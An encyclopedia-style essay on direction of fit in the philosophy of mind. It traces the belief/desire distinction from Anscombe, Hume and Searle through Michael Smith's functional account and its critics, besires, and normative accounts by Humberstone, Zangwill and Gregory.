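# Direction of fit: whether the difference between beliefs and desires explains why the world corrects only beliefs

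## Two ways a state of mind can match the world

In the philosophy of mind and language, "direction of fit" refers to a difference between two kinds of state, of which belief and desire are the standard examples. When a belief fails to match the world, the belief ought to change, but when a desire fails to match, the world ought to change, if anything ought to. Philosophers therefore call belief's direction of fit "mind-to-world" and desire's "world-to-mind". The distinction is important in ethics and the theory of action. *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost 2012), a doctoral dissertation opposed to the idea, lists disputes that draw on it, including whether a belief could move someone to act without help from a desire and whether virtue could be a form of knowledge.

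Most of the discussion draws on an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a book about what it is to act on purpose. In section 32, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose "butter" is written on both the list and the detective's record, but the man bought margarine. The detective can correct his record by replacing "butter" with "margarine". The shopper can't correct his mistake by changing his list, because, as Anscombe puts it, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance".

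In Anscombe's example, the man's own list expresses an intention and a list from his wife would serve as an order, but both have the same relation to what he buys, while the detective's record has a different one. Anscombe also restricts the case to one in which the mistake consists only in the mismatch between list and purchases. If the wife writes "butter" when the household has run out of eggs, her list is bad, but not because the man bought margarine.

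A later version of the story, from the American philosopher John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), shows how little the difference depends on the words. The shopper carries a list reading beans, butter, bacon and bread, and when the two men leave the supermarket the detective's list is identical. If the man took pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can correct his record at home by replacing one entry with the other. A shopper who did the same to his own list would still have no bacon. It would be just as odd for the detective to change the basket to fit his record. If he had listed bananas that were not in the basket, he could make the two match by slipping some in, but as Laitinen remarks in *Against Representations with Two Directions of Fit*, his job is to remove the entry. Laitinen suggests that the contrast may also apply to artefacts such as speed indicators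 and speed limit signs. If a car is travelling at 60, a speedometer showing 50 is faulty, but if a road sign shows 50, the driver is at fault and not the sign.

### Hume's argument and Austin's phrase

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that "passions", his word for desires and emotions together, cannot be mistaken in the way beliefs can. An idea is contrary to truth, he reasoned, when it disagrees with the object it represents, as a bad copy disagrees with its original. But a passion "contains not any representative quality", so it has nothing to disagree with. When he is angry, he says, his anger has no more reference to any other object than his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. Hume used this argument to support the larger view that reason alone moves nobody to act. That view survives in a modern form as the Humean theory of motivation, which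 holds that every motivated action needs a desire as well as a belief.

Hume thought people have some excuse for calling a passion unreasonable in two cases. A person may fear or hope for something because he wrongly supposes that a thing exists, or he may choose means that will not achieve his end. Hume's example is a longing for a fruit that he believes has an excellent taste. Once he is convinced that he is wrong about the taste, he says, "my longing ceases". In both cases, he places the fault in the judgment, not the passion. Present-day philosophers would call this longing a *derived* desire, because it rests on a belief about what the fruit will provide. A *basic* desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and on Hume's view no discovery about the world could show one to be unreasonable.

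Hume's conclusion has held up better than his argument. His comparison of desires with height goes too far, because a man's height is not about anything and nothing could fulfill it, whereas desires are about things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of wanting a mosquito to buzz off, a state directed at the mosquito and at the possibility of its leaving. If wanting were like being tall, we could not say whether the mosquito's departure was what we had wanted. Direction of fit offers a way to keep Hume's conclusion without his premise. On this view, a desire represents a state of affairs just as a belief does, but the desire is not mistaken if the world fails to match it.

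The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin coined the phrase "direction of fit" for a different distinction. Austin (1953), in *How to Talk*, imagined a tiny language whose only sentences have the form "1227 is a rhombus", where the number picks out an item and the last word names its type. A speaker may have the item and look for a name that suits it, or have the name and look for an item to go with it. Austin compared this to the difference between fitting a nut with a bolt and fitting a bolt with a nut, and called it a difference in direction of fit. Similarly, someone might hand over a daphnia, a kind of water flea, and ask what it is, or hand over a slide and ask which thing on it is the daphnia. In all these cases the speaker is making an assertion, which is wrong if the item is not of the type named, so both of Austin's directions fall on the detective's side of Anscombe's example.

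Searle's 1975 paper on the kinds of thing people do in speaking gave the phrase its present use. He noticed that some utterances, such as statements, descriptions and explanations, are meant to match the world, while others, such as requests, commands and promises, are meant to get the world to match them. He called this a difference in direction of fit and credited Anscombe with the best illustration of it he knew. In his book *Intentionality* (1983), he extended the distinction from speech to mind. This was a small step, because on his account stating something expresses a belief, promising expresses an intention, and requesting expresses a desire.

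Anscombe wrote about intentions and orders, and Frost points out that later writers replaced these with desires, which changes more than the wording. In Anscombe's story, a mismatch always means a mistake, either in the record or in the shopping, as when the shopper comes home with margarine instead of butter. But a man may merely wish there were butter in the house, without asking anyone to buy it or planning to buy it himself. His wish could go unfulfilled for a year without anyone having made a mistake. A false belief is an error, but an unfulfilled desire does not seem to involve one, so a theory that treats belief and desire as mirror images has to explain the difference.

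### One proposition, believed and desired

An example helps to explain the basic terms. In *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, Lauria (2017) describes a man named Sam who has two different attitudes toward the proposition *it is sunny in London* (p) while it is raining there.

To believe that p is to take p to be the case. Desire is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account is that to desire that p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring p about. Sam's desire is hard to fit into that account, since he can do nothing about the weather. The same entry discusses similar cases, such as wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. A defender can reply that these are only wishes, or that the disposition exists but is not exercised because no suitable action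 is available. Which reply is right makes little difference to the question of fit. Philosophers use the broad term "pro-attitude" for any state that favours an outcome, including wishes, hopes, desires and intentions.

The *content* of a belief or a desire is the proposition that follows the word "that". Sam's belief that it is sunny in London and his desire that it be sunny in London have the same content, p, just as the shopper and the detective end up with the same list. There is a *mismatch* when a state has the content p but p does not hold. A belief that p is *true*, and a desire that p is *fulfilled*, if p holds; otherwise the belief is false and the desire is unfulfilled.

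On these definitions, truth and fulfilment have the same condition, sunshine in London. The definitions don't explain why anyone should treat a false belief differently from an unfulfilled desire, yet people do. Lauria writes that when Sam believes it is sunny and it is raining, he should change his belief. When he desires that it be sunny and it is raining, he is disappointed, but the rain alone does not give him sufficient reason to stop wanting sun.

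Lauria also describes the contrast without mentioning directions. We can ask whether the content of a belief or desire obtains, and whether the belief or desire is correct. These questions have the same answer for a belief, because a correct belief is just a true one. But a good desire may be frustrated and a bad one fulfilled, as happens to virtuous people with bad luck and vicious people with better luck. Calling a belief false therefore criticizes it, whereas calling a desire unfulfilled only reports that its content does not obtain. The test assumes that desires can be correct or incorrect, which Hume would have denied of basic desires.

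The contrast is harder to draw when the content concerns the future. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, asks what separates an unfulfilled desire from a false belief about the future. Suppose that today Sam believes it will be sunny in London tomorrow, his sister wants it to be sunny, and it rains. Neither the belief nor the desire matches what happens. Searle answers that the belief is responsible for the mismatch in Sam's case and the world is responsible in his sister's. But the world cannot literally be responsible, and Kissine objects that Searle does not explain the metaphor. Searle also says that changing the belief corrects the mismatch and changing the desire does not. Kissine accepts this as a description of how rational people behave, but denies that it explains what the difference is.

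The standard terms are easy to misread. "Mind-to-world", the direction of fit of belief, is short for "the mind ought to fit the world". A reader who takes it to mean that the mind causes changes in the world will apply it to desires instead, because desires lead people to change things. To avoid this confusion, the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone proposed "thetic" for the direction of fit of belief and "telic" for that of desire, and some authors, including Frost, have followed him.

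### Three claims in one slogan

The usual slogan is that beliefs should fit the world and the world should fit desires. People who repeat it may have any of three different things in mind:

Causal claim: mismatch tends to remove beliefs and does not tend to remove desires.

Normative claim: mismatch counts against beliefs and does not count against desires.

Exclusive claim: the world corrects nothing but beliefs.

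To say that the world corrects a state of mind is shorthand for saying that evidence of how things are corrects it. Rain in London has no effect on Sam's opinions until he looks out of a window or someone phones to tell him. Evidence can correct a state by getting rid of it, or by giving Sam good reason to get rid of it, whether or not he does.

The causal claim is about what usually happens to people's beliefs and desires, and the normative claim is about what would be a failing in them. Either can hold in a case where the other fails. Sam may go on believing that it is sunny in London after three friends there have told him it is raining. He has kept his belief despite the evidence, but the evidence still counts against it. In the fable of the sour grapes, a fox that cannot reach the grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Here mismatch has removed a desire, which does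 not tend to happen according to the causal claim. Lauria holds that the fox was wrong to give up the desire merely because it could not get the grapes, and if that is right, the fable does not count against the normative claim. It is only weak evidence against the causal claim, which concerns tendencies, but it does show that evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

The world can also end desires, most often by fulfilling them. In Lauria's example, Sam stands in front of Niagara Falls and says that he wants to see Niagara Falls, which would puzzle anyone with him. Many philosophers conclude that a person stops desiring something once he believes he has it, though some dispute this. Even if the majority is right, seeing the waterfall ends Sam's desire by fulfilling it, without correcting it.

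The exclusive claim is the most ambitious, because something other than mismatch might correct a desire. Suppose the sun comes out over London, as Sam wanted, and he finds the heat unbearable. There is no mismatch, yet he seems to have learned something about his desire. Hume would have said that Sam's mistake was a false belief. Sam wanted the sun because he expected to enjoy it, so his desire for sun was derived from a basic desire to enjoy himself, which has not changed. This is a good reply when the person had a false belief of this kind, but it is less clear that there is always such a belief. Someone might come to dislike something he had wanted for its own sake, without ever having had an opinion about what it would be like. The exclusive claim would then need some other defence.

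Each claim therefore needs its own test. The causal claim can be tested against Michael Smith's attempt to define belief and desire by what contrary evidence does to them. The normative claim depends on whether anyone can state the rule that a false belief breaks and an unfulfilled desire does not. Decision theory and experiments on how people and animals learn what to want bear on the exclusive claim. Neural networks challenge all three claims, because one state in a network may serve as both a description and a goal.

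## Smith's account: contradicted beliefs fade, unfulfilled desires persist

The best-known attempt to make the causal claim precise is Michael Smith's, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith wanted to replace the metaphor of fitting with a plain description of what beliefs and desires do. On his definition, a belief that p "tends to go out of existence" when its owner has a perception with the content that not p. A desire that p tends to endure through the same perception, and it disposes its owner to bring it about that p. Suppose Sam believes that it is sunny in London and also wants it to be. When he comes out of a station there and sees rain, he stops believing that it is sunny but still wants it to be, and this desire would incline him to change the weather if he could.

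Philosophers call this kind of definition functional because it identifies a state by its causes and effects. It covers beliefs that nothing has yet contradicted, because it describes what would happen if something did. Smith introduced it with "very roughly" and "inter alia", so he was not claiming that this is the only difference between belief and desire.

He deliberately kept the word "ought" out of his definitions of belief and desire. As Law (2007) explains in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Smith planned to use these notions to analyse judgments about what people ought to do, so including "ought" would have made the analysis circular.

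Smith's choice of the word "perception" avoids another circle. The rain doesn't affect Sam's belief until Sam takes it in, so the definition has to mention some state of mind that represents the rain. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, the most thorough criticism of Smith's definition, point out that this state can't be *perceiving that* it is raining. We would not say someone perceives that the road is wet unless she believed it was wet, so the definition of belief would already contain belief. A perception *with the content that* the road is wet is different, because a driver can have one and dismiss it as an illusion. It is also not enough for Sam to see an event that makes his belief false. Oedipus can watch his mother enter a room and still believe that his mother is not there, because he does not know who she is.

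### From having a goal to having a desire

Smith used the definition to defend the Humean theory of motivation. The theory is about *motivating* reasons, the states of mind that explain why somebody acted, and not about *normative* reasons, which would justify the act. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives the example of a man standing on someone's foot. He has a normative reason to get off. His motivating reason for staying there is that he wants to hurt the person and believes that this hurts. Smith's argument goes roughly like this:

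1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
2. To have the goal that p is to be in a state that tends to endure when one has a perception with the content that not p, and that disposes one to bring it about that p.
3. A state that behaves in this way is a desire that p.
4. No belief behaves in this way.
5. So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire, and no belief can take its place.

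Anscombe's shopper shows why the second step is plausible. If he stopped wanting butter in his basket whenever he noticed there was none, he would never buy any.

In *Reason and Desire* (1988), Smith argues that beliefs cannot be motives but allows that they might produce desires. In ordinary inference, a rational man who believes that p, and that if p then q, will come to believe that q, but nobody would call the first two beliefs his motives for the third. (A motivated belief, in the ordinary sense, is one that someone holds because he wants it to be true.) Similarly, suppose that reason requires us to want to help another person get what she wants whenever we believe we can. A rational man with that belief would acquire the desire, and the belief would explain the desire without being a motive for it. Smith was answering Christine Korsgaard, who had argued that nobody can rule out beliefs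 as motives without first settling which principles of practical reason there are. He thought that Kantians, who base morality on reason, could accept his argument about motives and keep their view of morality.

Mark Platts, whose account of direction of fit Smith was developing, objected that hopes and wishes also have a content that the world is meant to match, so a state with that direction of fit need not be a desire. Smith replied that the Humean can talk of pro-attitudes instead. Holton cautions that if a pro-attitude is whatever gets a person to act, then every action comes from a pro-attitude by definition, and the Humean theory is uninformative. If desires have some further feature, it is not obvious that every action comes from a state that has it. Intentions seem to move people, yet people control their intentions in a way that they do not control their desires. Holton also mentions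 a man who compulsively switches on every radio he finds but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it, and it is odd to insist that he wants the radios on.

Other critics have looked for desires that do not motivate anyone. Swartzer (2015) cites two patients with clinical depression who reported that they could not act on things they strongly wanted to do. Swartzer concedes that a Humean can answer that the patients were motivated, but too weakly to notice it. A 2024 article on Smith's argument in the journal *Synthese* also accepts this answer, but points out that if people can be unaware of their motives, and wrong about how strong they are, then no patient's report could count against the view that desires always motivate. The article treats this as a fault in Smith's argument, and leaves open whether some other argument for the Humean theory would do better.

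In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith still describes a motivating reason as a desire for something for its own sake paired with a belief about how to get it, although he now thinks his earlier book was wrong about what makes such desires open to criticism. Some philosophers prefer to say that a person is motivated by the consideration she attends to, for example that her neighbour is in need. Smith grants that this is right in a sense, but argues that the consideration moves her only because she already wants to help people in need, and that creatures that never deliberate also act.

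### Could one state do both jobs?

Philosophers have most disputed the claim that no belief behaves like a desire, because of moral judgments. The judgment that adultery is wrong seems to be true or false, as beliefs are, but it also seems to move the people who make it, as desires do. If a moral judgment is a single state with both directions of fit, a person can act on it without a separate desire. Philosophers call such states *besires*, a word they credit to J. E. J. Altham.

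Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that the idea of a besire is "just plain incoherent". By his definition, when someone with a besire that p had a perception with the content that not p, the besire would tend to go out of existence as a belief and tend to endure as a desire. No state can tend to do both in the same circumstances.

This is a good argument against a state that is both a belief that p and a desire that p, but few defenders of besires have proposed one. Holton's example is the belief that racism is wrong. Nobody thinks this belief comes with a desire to make racism wrong. If it comes with any desire, it is a desire that there be less racism. Danielle Bromwich (2010) makes the same point about adultery. Her belief that adultery is wrong would disappear if she found a decisive reason to think it false. It also disposes her to be faithful and to condemn adulterers, but not to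 try to make adultery wrong. These tendencies do not conflict, because the state fades when one proposition is contradicted and moves her to bring about a different one.

Smith's argument has a gap even when only one proposition is involved. He defines desire as a state that both persists when contradicted and moves the agent to act. Only the persistence is incompatible with fading. Suppose a runner halfway through a marathon is convinced that she will finish, and this conviction keeps her going. If she breaks an ankle, the conviction vanishes. This may be false of real runners, and Smith would say that a desire to finish keeps her going. But the description is consistent, and his definition does not show that a state that gives way to contrary evidence cannot move the agent until that evidence arrives.

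Smith also argues that any supposed besire is really a belief and a desire, either of which could in principle exist without the other. Holton thinks that once the charge of incoherence fails, the only remaining objection to besires is an appeal to simplicity, on the grounds that they explain nothing pairs of beliefs and desires don't already explain. That is a reasonable ground for doing without besires, but a single case that pairs explain badly would undermine it.

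Fileva (2021), in *A State of Besire*, argues that hope can resemble both belief and desire. Her example is a novelist who has self-published a book, sold twenty copies and hopes to win the Nobel Prize. He may go on hoping until the announcement, but once someone else has won, his hope will tend to vanish, as a belief would. Before then it is more like a desire, because it survives strong evidence that would remove a belief. Similarly, an employee whose boss tells him he won't get a raise stops believing that he will get one, but he may still hope that she will change her mind. Fileva therefore proposes that a state is belief-like if it tends to give way to evidence that not p, and desire-like if it tends to persist despite such evidence. A state can be both, because it may give way to conclusive evidence but persist through evidence that is merely strong.

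Fileva also denies that hope is only a belief plus a desire. Vera and Alex each receive a lottery ticket. Both would like to win, and both believe they might but probably won't. Alex daydreams about what he would buy and looks forward to the draw, while Vera thinks the odds are too poor to bother hoping. This is good evidence that hope involves something more, although the extra element could be a habit of attention rather than a third kind of attitude. Ordinary beliefs also persist through weak evidence against them, so unless Fileva specifies how strong the evidence has to be, every belief will count as desire-like to some extent under her revised definition.

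A different defence of the Humean view accepts that a state may have two directions of fit but denies that both matter equally. Jacobson-Horowitz (2006), in *Motivational cognitivism and the argument from direction of fit*, argues that only the *dominant* direction determines an attitude's character and function. The kind of attitude seems to fix which direction is dominant. If so, every belief is dominantly mind-to-world, whatever it is about, and no belief motivates anyone. This would answer Holton and Bromwich, since a moral belief that also disposes someone to act would still be primarily a belief.

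Jacobson-Horowitz also argues that in practical reasoning a belief's authority comes from what it represents. When someone is deciding what to do, her belief that an act is wrong makes a demand on her because of its content, so its dominant direction is then world-to-mind. When the question is whether the belief is true, its dominant direction is mind-to-world. On this view, moral beliefs can motivate after all. The notion of dominance can therefore be used to argue either that moral beliefs motivate or that they don't, and Smith's definition doesn't help us choose, because it doesn't specify which of a state's tendencies is dominant.

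### Beliefs that stay and desires that go

All of this assumes that the definition sorts ordinary beliefs and desires correctly, and Sobel and Copp argue that it doesn't. In their examples, Fred is sure that it will not rain, and he stays just as confident when he sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain. Nicole is sure that God exists, and she remains sure while admitting that the evil in the world makes it appear otherwise. If a belief is a state that tends to go when appearances are against it, Fred and Nicole would seem not to believe these things, but only to wish them true. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance of any kind would tend to shake him, yet this is a clear example of a belief.

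Sue's case is the reverse, because it involves a desire that fades. She says she supports the 49ers, an American football team, but her friends have noticed that she switches to whichever team has been winning lately. Her desire that the 49ers do well tends to disappear when they do badly, so by Smith's definition it would be a belief that they will win. Someone might reply that Sue wants to be supporting whichever team wins. Sobel and Copp answer that she can satisfy that desire only by wanting a particular team to win, and that this second desire is the one that disappears.

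Sue's desire for a 49ers victory looks like a derived one, since it disappears along with a belief. It is unusual because it rests on the belief that the 49ers will win, which is also what she desires. Smith could handle this case by limiting his definition to basic desires, but he would then need another account of what makes derived desires desires, including most of those that lead people to go shopping.

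Smith saw that some desires would cause trouble for his account and suggested an amendment: a desire that p may show itself in a willingness to buy tickets in a lottery that offers p as a prize. This helps with people who can do nothing to bring about what they want. It doesn't help with Sue, even though she could buy a ticket for a 49ers victory while her loyalty lasts. As Sobel and Copp say, she wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, and a victory handed out as a prize would not be that. The same is true of anything a person wants somebody to earn. In other cases, such as Sam's sunshine, the lottery makes sense but the person believes that nobody has the power to award the prize.

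Defenders of Smith's definition can emphasize the phrase "tends to". Law, who thinks the definition fails, suggests that Smith probably means that every belief has a disposition to give way to contrary perceptions, which other conditions can block. Smith can't mean that most beliefs give way and some do not, because then something else would have to make the stubborn ones beliefs. Sugar, for example, is soluble even though it won't dissolve in water that is already saturated with it. Similarly, Fred's belief might have the disposition while his overconfidence blocks it. On this reading, Fred and Nicole are not counterexamples, and neither are the psychiatric patients Law mentions, whose delusions resist correction. The same reading would cover desires that people give up when they see that they can't have what they want.

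Law's own counterexample is harder to answer. A lecturer draws two parallel lines of equal length on a board, checks them with a metre-stick, and then adds the arrowheads that produce the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines now look unequal to him, but he still believes that they are equal, and there is no reason to think that his belief has even a suppressed tendency to fade. Sobel and Copp similarly say that an experienced driver who seems to see a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency at all to stop believing that the road is dry.

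One could insist that the tendency is present in these cases but something blocks it. The obvious blocker, though, is another belief. The lecturer trusts his metre-stick more than his eyes, and the driver knows about mirages. Smith would then have to say that a contrary perception removes a belief when the person does not believe the perception to be misleading, and that puts belief back into the definition.

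### What has to do the contradicting

Sobel and Copp develop this difficulty into a dilemma. Smith's definition describes how an existing state responds to a new one. If the new state is a belief that not p, or implies one, the definition is circular because it explains belief in terms of belief. If the new state is only an appearance that not p, the definition is not circular, but it gives the wrong results because people can dismiss appearances.

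They consider a possibility between the two, in which the new state is a perception that the person counts as evidence against p. This handles the mirage better, since the driver does not count the shimmer on the road as evidence of water. But to count something as evidence against p is to judge that it supports not-p, and that judgment is a belief.

A last option is to say nothing about what kind of state the newcomer is, except that its content is that not p. This works as long as beliefs and desires are the only states under consideration. A belief that p tends to go when a belief that not p arrives. A desire that p survives the arrival of a belief that not p, and arguably survives a desire that not p as well, since people often knowingly want incompatible things. So if any state with the content that not p can drive out a state with the content that p, the second state must be a belief.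 But people have other kinds of state, and these spoil the test:

| State already present | New state | Does the first tend to go? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that p | Belief that not p | Yes |
| Belief that p | Desire that not p | No |
| Desire that p | Belief that not p | No |
| Desire that p | Desire that not p | Arguably not |
| Intention that p | Desire that not p | To some extent |
| Desire that p | Contentment that not p | To some extent |

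A woman who intends to visit Paris may drop the plan when she finds that she would rather not go, although her intention was never a belief. Someone who wanted to see Paris may lose the desire after becoming content with not having seen it. Sobel and Copp conclude that direction of fit may be no more than a metaphor. They do not reject functional definitions in general, but they expect a successful one to use many differences between beliefs and desires, such as differences in the inferences they support. Smith had acknowledged such differences in a footnote.

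How much the circularity matters depends on what Smith was trying to do. Sobel and Copp report that Lloyd Humberstone did not think Smith was analyzing the concept of belief, in which case the circularity is harmless. They reply that Smith presented his account as an answer to the question of what a desire is. They seem to be right, since Smith's argument about goals depends on identifying a desire by its role. Even if the account fails as a definition, it can still be true. People who come to believe that it is raining in London generally stop believing that it is sunny there, but they can go on wanting sunshine.

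Such a statement can't do everything Smith needs. Mary Clayton Coleman calls this the fundamental weakness of his defence of the Humean theory, arguing that no single conception of direction of fit can support all its stages. Smith's own wording shifts between two meanings. In *Reason and Desire*, the discovery that a belief does not match the world is "ground for changing the belief", which means a reason that a person can have and ignore. In *The Moral Problem*, the belief simply tends to go away. Pettit (1987), in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, had already replied to Smith's first paper that its arguments would not settle the issue in the Humeans' favour.

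When people take what they see as evidence that p is false, they usually stop believing p, and they often go on wanting it to be the case. The stubborn believer and the fickle fan are exceptions to this tendency, but they are less of a problem for the causal claim than for the definition, because a tendency can have exceptions if it isn't used to define beliefs and desires. Chemists can explain why sugar dissolves by describing how water molecules pull the sugar molecules apart, but Smith gives no such explanation of the tendency. If giving way to contrary perceptions is part of what makes a state a belief, as Smith proposed, then saying that these states give way because they are beliefs doesn't explain why they do. His definition leaves open why people have some states that give way and others that don't.

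## Accounts that say what ought to change

Smith tried to describe what beliefs and desires do when evidence goes against them. Other philosophers think the difference lies in what *ought* to happen. On their accounts Fred, who stayed sure of dry weather under enormous black clouds, is not a counterexample, because a rule can hold even when someone breaks it. A rule would also explain what is wrong with a false belief, whereas Smith's tendency implies only that contradicted beliefs usually go away. It is difficult to state a rule that false beliefs break and unfulfilled desires do not, and to say what kind of rule it is.

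### Responsibility and repair

Searle holds that a belief is responsible for matching the world, and that the world is, "so to speak", at fault when a desire goes unfulfilled. His test is whether changing the mental state puts matters right. Changing a false belief does, but giving up an unfulfilled desire does not. Searle treats direction of fit as a primitive notion that cannot be analysed further. Frost calls this a "no theory" theory, because Searle never explains what kind of responsibility a belief or the world could have, or how much "so to speak" qualifies his claim.

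The repair test works only for someone who already knows which mismatches are faults. If Sam stops wanting sun, he no longer has an unfulfilled desire, just as he no longer has a false belief once he changes his mind. Both changes end the mismatch, so if only one counts as a repair, that must be because the false belief was already a fault and the unfulfilled desire was not. Kissine, summarizing Searle's view, adds that the world bears the responsibility "at least from the viewpoint of this subject", which is more plausible than saying that the world is at fault.

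Mark Platts gave a fuller statement in *Ways of Meaning* (1979). He wrote that falsity is "a decisive failing" in a belief, and that people should discard false beliefs. When the world does not match a desire, that alone is not a failing in the desire or a reason to discard it, and "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires". As Sobel and Copp note, Platts did not endorse this distinction. He suspected that all desires involve some belief.

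Platts says that the world, "crudely", should change to fit our desires, but it is unclear what "should" means here. Frost points out that if a man wants to commit a murder out of curiosity, there is no moral sense in which the world should change to suit him. Perhaps "should" means only that he has a reason to act. But then Platts would be implying that people have decisive reason to do whatever they want, just because they want it, and even philosophers who trace all reasons back to desires would qualify that. The claim about beliefs needs no such qualification, because if the man has a false belief about where his victim lives, the belief is mistaken however wicked his purpose.

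Platts's passage makes two separable claims, though. The first is that falsity is a failing in a belief, while non-fulfilment is not a failing in a desire. The second is about what should change when a belief or desire doesn't match the world. The murderer is a problem only for the second claim, because we can say that his wish is wicked, and that its being unfulfilled is no mistake, without saying that the world ought to change to fulfil it. The normative claim, that mismatch counts against beliefs and not against desires, needs only the first. But Platts doesn't explain why falsity should be a failing when non-fulfilment is not.

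Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, doubts that direction of fit could provide one. If someone assumes that p in order to derive a contradiction from it, the fact that p is false gives them no reason to drop the assumption. Someone pretending to be Harry Potter at a fantasy convention needn't stop just because he isn't Harry Potter. Yet in assuming and fantasizing, as in believing, a person represents things as being a certain way. Archer concludes that whether a person should revise an attitude when its content is false depends on the attitude's aim, which is truth for belief but not for fantasy.

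Archer therefore ties direction of fit to inference. From "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, then Professor Smith is away", we can infer that Professor Smith is away. We can't infer it from the same conditional and the command "Shut the office door!" Wanting the door shut doesn't support the inference either, because the desire is consistent with the door's being open. But the man at the convention can reason that if he is Harry Potter, then Voldemort killed his parents. This is a real difference between beliefs and desires, but it can't explain why mismatch counts against beliefs, because fantasies also support inferences and mismatch doesn't count against them. On Archer's view the explanation has to come from the aim of belief, and "aiming at truth" is no less metaphorical than "fitting the world".

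### Intentions about one's own states

In *Direction of Fit* (1992), Lloyd Humberstone looked for the source of the rule in the believer. What makes a state a belief or a desire, he proposed, is partly a further intention that its owner has. He wrote the two intentions like this:

Belief: Intend (¬Bp / ¬p)

Desire: Intend (p / Wp)

Here "B" stands for believing, "W" for wanting, "¬" for "not", and the stroke for "given that". Someone who believes that p intends not to believe that p, given that p is false. Someone who wants p intends that p should hold, given that she wants it. The item after the stroke stays fixed, and the item before it has to be adjusted to fit. For belief, the fixed item is a fact about the world and the adjustable one is a state of mind, while for desire the reverse is true. This states the two directions exactly, and it explains why a false belief is a failing, since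 if Sam is wrong about the weather, he has fallen short of something he intended.

Humberstone considered weaker attitudes for this role and rejected them. If the believer merely valued not having false beliefs, a false belief that was wonderful to have might wrongly escape criticism. For example, a man's false belief about how well his friends think of him may do him good, but it is still open to criticism.

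The formula for desire fails when people disown what they want. Someone who has given up smoking may crave a cigarette but intend not to smoke, so by the formula his craving is not a desire. Humberstone saw the problem and said that "intend" was the wrong word, because it implies too much commitment, but he did not supply the right one. Frost calls the missing attitude a "humberstention" and complains that we know only what it is not. Cases like the smoker's show that it can't be an intention, and Humberstone himself had ruled out desires and evaluations. A similar problem seems to affect the formula for belief. Suppose Sam believes that his sister's illness is mild, and would rather go on believing it whatever the facts. He seems to lack the intention the formula requires, but his belief is still mistaken if the illness is severe.

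Frost thinks the account has a worse fault in being circular. An intention has the world-to-mind direction of fit, so Humberstone explains the direction of belief using a state with the opposite direction, and the direction of desire using a state that already has it. He acknowledged this and defended himself against one version of the charge. The circularity does little harm if the formulas are only meant to show how the two directions differ, which they do well. It matters more if we want to know why a false belief is a mistake. If the answer is that believers intend to avoid false beliefs, we then need to know why nobody could believe anything without that intention.

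### What each state would make rational

Nick Zangwill's *Direction of Fit and Normative Functionalism* (1998) distinguishes beliefs from desires by looking at which states make other states rational, without appealing to these extra intentions. In this account, a state with the content p is a belief only if the perceptual experience that p would make the state rational. It is a desire only if the state would, by itself, make it rational to intend to bring about p.

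Zangwill (2009), in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, calls these norms "horizontal" because they hold between one state of mind and another, whereas "vertical" norms hold between a state of mind and the world. Other considerations can outweigh horizontal norms. A man who seems to see a dagger has some reason to believe that there is a dagger in front of him, even if he knows he is hallucinating and should not believe it all things considered. A person can also be subject to a norm without being at all disposed to obey it.

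These qualifications help with the counterexamples to Smith's definition. The lecturer who measured the two lines on his board before adding the arrowheads has no tendency to believe that they are unequal, but Zangwill's account doesn't require one. Zangwill can say that the lines' looking unequal gives the lecturer some reason to think they are, and that his measurement gives him a much better reason to think they aren't. The account can also handle Fred, whose confidence in dry weather is irrational.

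Sobel and Copp reply that Zangwill has the same problem as Smith. He needs a state that is not a belief but bears on other beliefs exactly as a belief would, and they doubt there is one. This demand seems too strong, because an experience can give a person some reason to believe something without having all the force of a belief. But Zangwill's account still has trouble with beliefs about things people can't perceive, such as Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 or Sam's belief that it will be sunny tomorrow. To cover these, he would have to add other things that make beliefs rational. The obvious addition is inference from other beliefs, but then he would be using belief to explain belief.

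Zangwill avoided vertical norms, such as the rule that one should believe that p only if p is true, but can properly desire that p when p is false. Such a rule presupposes that a belief that matches the world is true, whereas a desire that matches it is merely satisfied. Zangwill therefore remarked that it "just raises the problem of how to distinguish between truth and satisfaction". Sobel and Copp agree and set such rules aside.

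Zangwill's horizontal norms have their own problem. They explain why evidence of a mismatch counts against a belief, but not why the mismatch itself makes the belief mistaken. If Sam's friends trick him with a flawless fake weather report, his belief that it is sunny may be perfectly rational, and it violates no horizontal norm, but it is still false. Zangwill similarly allows that a brain in a vat, fed illusory experiences, might reason impeccably and be wrong about nearly everything.

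Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, also states the difference in terms of reasons, and argues that Humberstone's analysis has a problem like the standard one for Smith's. Gregory holds that the facts can give us a reason to revise our beliefs, and our desires can give us a reason to change the facts. More exactly, a state is a desire that p if it gives the person who has it a *subjective* reason to make p true when p is false. A subjective reason is one a person has from their own point of view, whether or not it would justify what they do.

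This account avoids the awkwardness in Platts's statement, because nobody has to say that the world should do anything. The would-be murderer has a subjective reason to kill, even if nothing counts in favour of killing. The account also makes Kissine's remark about the subject's viewpoint precise. The craving is a harder case, because a former smoker who sees nothing good in smoking might deny that his craving gives him any reason to smoke, even from his own point of view. Gregory could answer that it gives him a weak reason, which his other reasons easily outweigh, and that answer seems acceptable.

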